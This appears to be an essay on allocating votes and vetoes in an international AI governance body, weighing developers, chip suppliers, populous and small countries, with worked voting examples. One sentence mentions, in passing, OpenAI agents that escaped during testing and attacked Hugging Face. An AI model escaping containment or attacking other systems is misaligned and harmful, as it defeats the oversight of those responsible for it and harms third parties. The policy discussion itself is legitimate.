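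A veto would probably matter more to the United States than to China. The United States lost the UN vote on AI in November, while China was on the winning side. China has also joined WAICO with one vote and no veto, although WAICO has not tried to limit AI training. In 1945, the Soviet Union was in the position the United States is in now, because it expected no support from other members of the Security Council.

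### Countries that supply chips or host data centres

A few places make chips and chipmaking machines that frontier AI developers can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, and China would oppose giving it one, so a UN body might have to regulate the chip industry without a vote from Taiwan.

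These suppliers could help enforce a limit on training by refusing to sell to a country that breaks it, which is a good reason to include them and perhaps to give them more weight in decisions about tracking chips. A veto is defensible only over duties that a supplier must carry out itself, since a tracking system would have a large gap if ASML or Taiwan's manufacturers refused to join. Suppliers shouldn't have a veto over the limit on training, because supplying chips doesn't give them more to lose from an accident.

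Countries that supply chips also have influence without extra votes, but they may lose it if they restrict sales. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence but nothing more advanced. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. The longer other countries restrict sales, the more reason China has to catch up.

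Countries that only host data centres are easier to replace. On 16 November 2026, the United States announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments of those chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer is a company with its headquarters in the United States. None of the five governments had a vote on the rules. A host country can inspect or close a data centre on its own territory, but a developer can usually build the next one somewhere else. So hosts should have a say in how inspections work, but their claim to a veto is weak.

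China develops advanced AI and also supplies materials essential to it. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If countries also received votes for controlling essential supplies, China could claim votes as both a developer and a supplier.

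### Populous countries without frontier developers

India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have about 2.4 billion people, nearly 30% of the world's population. If an accident killed people everywhere, more of them would die in these five countries than in the United States and China combined. But the five have no good alternative to joining an AI body, because a country that stays out is exposed to the same accidents and has no vote on how to prevent them.

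Countries that don't develop advanced AI are in a bad bargaining position because they would gain from joining even a body that gave them very little influence. The developers therefore don't need to offer them more. If these countries' residents are to count equally, the founders have to write that into the rules as a matter of fairness.

The usual way to give weight to populous countries without frontier AI developers, such as India and Nigeria, is to allocate votes by population. Individual vetoes are harder to justify, since a limit on frontier training can work without these countries. But population votes combined with a high threshold would let them block decisions together. If a decision needed the support of countries with two-thirds of the world's people, China and India could block it by themselves, because they have about 35%. The United States, with 4%, would need many allies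 to do so. The rule would therefore help China but not the United States, the other leading AI developer, so it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept it.

Giving these countries more votes wouldn't necessarily produce stricter limits. Jones's model implies that poorer societies should accept more danger in exchange for growth, if that growth reaches them. The case for giving them weight is that their people have a lot at stake, however their governments vote.

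### Small and highly exposed countries

In November 2026, Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. They also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. So small countries are asking for access to AI as well as protection from it, and a vote on training limits would address only part of what they want.

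Guterres told the summit that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it and that some are less able than others to deal with its dangers, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). A cyberattack that a large country could absorb might shut down a small country's only hospital network or port. If stakes are measured per person, the small country's residents may have more to lose than Americans do.

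Weighting votes by population would ignore this. Barbados has about 0.003% of the world's people, so its vote would almost never affect a decision. With one vote for each of 193 countries and a simple majority, its vote would decide the outcome about 6% of the time if the others voted at random. But with equal votes, countries that together have less than 5% of the world's people could form a majority.

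A separate chamber would protect small countries from being ignored without letting them outvote everyone else. Giving each small country a veto would go much too far, because any one of more than a hundred governments could block a limit or sell its consent. Founders could also offer small countries the computing power they have asked for, as the ozone fund paid developing countries to comply with limits on chemicals.

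### Would vetoes bring the leading developers in?

The argument for giving vetoes to the countries developing advanced AI assumes that the United States and China would join a body that gave them one. The evidence that the United States would join is weak. At the Security Council, it objected to the very idea of international control of AI and did not ask for better terms. It had earlier stayed out of the League of Nations, where it would have had a veto, and the Seabed Authority, where the voting rule suited it.

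The leader in a race to advanced AI may be harder to persuade to join an agreement than its rival. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a country and losing is worth −10. A leader with a 70% chance of winning expects to gain 4 from racing, and its rival expects to lose 4. The rival would accept almost any agreement, while the leader would want one worth more than 4.

Now suppose racing also has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 50. The leader's expected gain of 4 becomes an expected loss of 1.4 (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 50), so it should want an agreement too. If the chance of catastrophe is only 1%, it still expects to gain about 3.5 and should keep racing. The leader's demands for joining an agreement therefore depend heavily on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

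People disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills the human race by the end of the decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Better evidence about the danger might do more than a veto to bring the United States into an agreement.

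If the founders offer vetoes, the details matter a great deal. The table compares three rules for the five-state body, in which A and B are the developers. Each rule requires three of the five votes.

| Rule | A's average benefit | C, D and E's combined average | Total for all five | Limit that only A opposes | Limit that A and B oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 2.25 | 3 | 7.1 | Passes | Passes |
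| A and B can block together | 2.6 | 2.5 | 7.3 | Passes | Fails |
| A and B can each block alone | 2.6 | 0.5 | 5.3 | Fails | Fails |

A gets exactly the same average whether it shares a veto with B or each has its own. With separate vetoes, A can stop more of the proposals it dislikes, but B can stop more of the proposals A likes, and the two effects cancel out. The same is true for B. Separate vetoes hurt only the other three states, which lose almost everything.

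This assumes that every state is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal. If A mostly wants to prevent limits, it will prefer its own veto, because it makes few proposals that B could block. Under a shared veto, A may also defy a limit that B and two other states impose on it. The United States would fear such defiance from China, so it would probably reject a shared veto even though the two countries could use it to protect a common interest.

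Other countries should perhaps concede no more than a narrower individual veto. It could cover new permanent limits on training, but not incident reports, inspections or penalties for breaking existing limits. If it also covered temporary pauses, a developer could keep running a dangerous system while the others argued about whether it was safe.

### Who stays out, and how much risk is left?

The table shows how much of the world's AI computing power different groups would cover, using the shares from March 2025.

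| Arrangement | Likely to stay out at first | Share of computing power covered |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies without the United States | United States, China, Russia | Less than 10% |
| Coalition of democracies with the United States | China, Russia | 75% to 85% |
| US-China core | Everyone else | 90% |
| Universal body without the United States | United States | Up to 25% |

If risk is proportional to computing power, a body whose members hold 25% of the world's computing power would have to halve their risk to reduce the world's total by 12.5%. The United States and China could achieve the same reduction by cutting their own risk by 14%. Coverage therefore matters more than strictness, up to a point, and a weak agreement that includes both countries can be better than a strict one that includes neither.

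### A coalition of democracies

The countries that signed the Call are currently the closest thing to a coalition, although several, such as Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, are not democracies. Norway's prime minister compared the institution the signatories want to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's members include all the major nuclear powers, but a coalition without the United States and China would not include all the major AI powers.

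Members of such a coalition could still agree on tests that a system must pass before anyone sells it in their countries, and they could share reports of incidents. They have some influence over chip-making equipment because they include the Netherlands. If their interests are similar, they could also decide by majority vote, without vetoes.

The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments should start with laws they already have, because a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. It says the EU and the US government could enforce European rules and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

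But rules about sales have a serious gap because they don't cover testing, which is when the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped. The coalition can't regulate what happens inside an American laboratory without the American government.

If the United States joined, the coalition would cover most frontier training, but its members would probably accept only limits that kept them ahead of China. Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead", and a coalition that paused for longer than its lead would lose that lead. If the lead were a year, the coalition could pause for a few months to fix a safety problem, but it couldn't wait indefinitely for a proof of safety.

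### A US-China core

The United States and China have begun to make agreements on AI. In September 2026, they set up a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, and both published nearly the same wording, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

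The results so far are limited. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

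Trump's position has moved a little. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed. In November he said both countries wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, though he ruled out any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together.

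A core group of two developer countries can adopt only the limits that both want. Those limits could be extensive if both countries came to fear an accident, but would be minimal if both were confident of avoiding one. Countries with 79% of the world's people would be outside the group.

Other countries would find it hard to join later on fair terms. By then the two founders would have settled what counted as dangerous, and neither would want a newcomer who might side with the other. Outsiders could bargain for fair terms in advance. Suppliers of chips and equipment, for example, could refuse to help enforce a US-China limit unless the treaty promised seats and specified the votes attached to them.

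The core also can't contain the risk alone forever. Open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones, so a limit that binds two countries today may soon have to bind many more.

### A universal body with chambers

Guterres wants UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A body in which every country has a seat could have a chamber for each of the four groups: developers, suppliers and hosts, populous countries, and small or highly exposed countries. No group could then be outvoted on everything.

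The United States would not join under its present policy. Even if it did, needing approval from all four chambers might lead to few decisions. If each chamber independently supported 80% of proposals, only 41% would pass all four.

The founders could make deadlock less likely by copying the Seabed Authority's rule, under which an ordinary decision fails only if a majority of a chamber votes against it. In a developers' chamber with two members, both would have to vote against a decision to block it. This is the shared veto from the table above, and it would leave the other states most of their influence. If the treaty instead required a majority of each chamber to vote in favour, either developer could block a decision alone, and the other states would lose that influence.

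The Call proposes an institution that would convene states when a system crosses a capability threshold. Crossing the threshold should trigger the meeting automatically, because the chambers could block the meeting if it required a vote. Someone other than the developer would have to determine whether a system had crossed the threshold.

A universal body without the United States could still define incidents, run a reporting system and train evaluators in countries that have none. It would also already be in place if an accident changed American policy. But it couldn't stop most frontier training, and a strict limit that bound only China and smaller developers might lead China to leave.

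### Do governments speak for their AI companies?

At the September meeting, company executives asked the Security Council for rules that the US government rejected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed common testing standards, systems to verify commitments and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

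Companies may ask for different things in private than in public, and their public requests can also suit their business. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, urged the Council to support greater use of open-source AI. His company runs a platform for it. Other countries can't easily tell whether an American veto would serve Americans in general, the companies or the government of the day.

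Foreign ownership further weakens a government's claim to speak for its residents. Suppose a limit costs A's leading developer 9 in profits and gives the rest of A's residents extra safety worth 3. If residents own the whole company, A's net loss is 6, which is its average stake in the five-state example. If foreigners own half, A's residents lose only 4.5 in profits, and their net loss is 1.5. If foreigners own 70%, the limit leaves A's residents with a net gain of 0.3, but A's government might still oppose it and claim a stake of 6.

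This leaves out jobs and taxes, which would raise A's stake again. But it shows why company profits are a poor basis for national votes. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An AI body could require these companies to hand over test results and incident records without giving them a vote.

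### What happens when the leaders change?

Votes based on today's AI industry could quickly become outdated. In the March 2025 dataset, China had a fifth as much computing power as the United States. If American computing power doubled every year and China's tripled, China would overtake the United States within four years. American policy also affects the balance. Head Topics reported that in November Trump suggested China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips once newer ones had surpassed them, perhaps in two or three years.

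If two named countries held vetoes, it would be hard to remove the veto of one that fell behind in AI, and a country that developed advanced AI later would have none. Giving a veto to any country whose companies train systems above some level of capability would give governments a reason to reach that level. It seems safer to place obligations, such as inspections, on countries with more capable systems and to base votes mostly on population, with a minimum for small countries.

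If the developers refuse to join on those terms, an independent secretariat could apply published criteria every few years to decide which of them hold privileges. The developers shouldn't judge who qualifies, although the IAEA's Board does this for its own designated seats.

The treaty also has to specify whether existing limits stay in force when a veto ends. If they do, a developer about to lose its veto has a reason to negotiate early, whereas if they lapse with the veto, it can wait for them to end.
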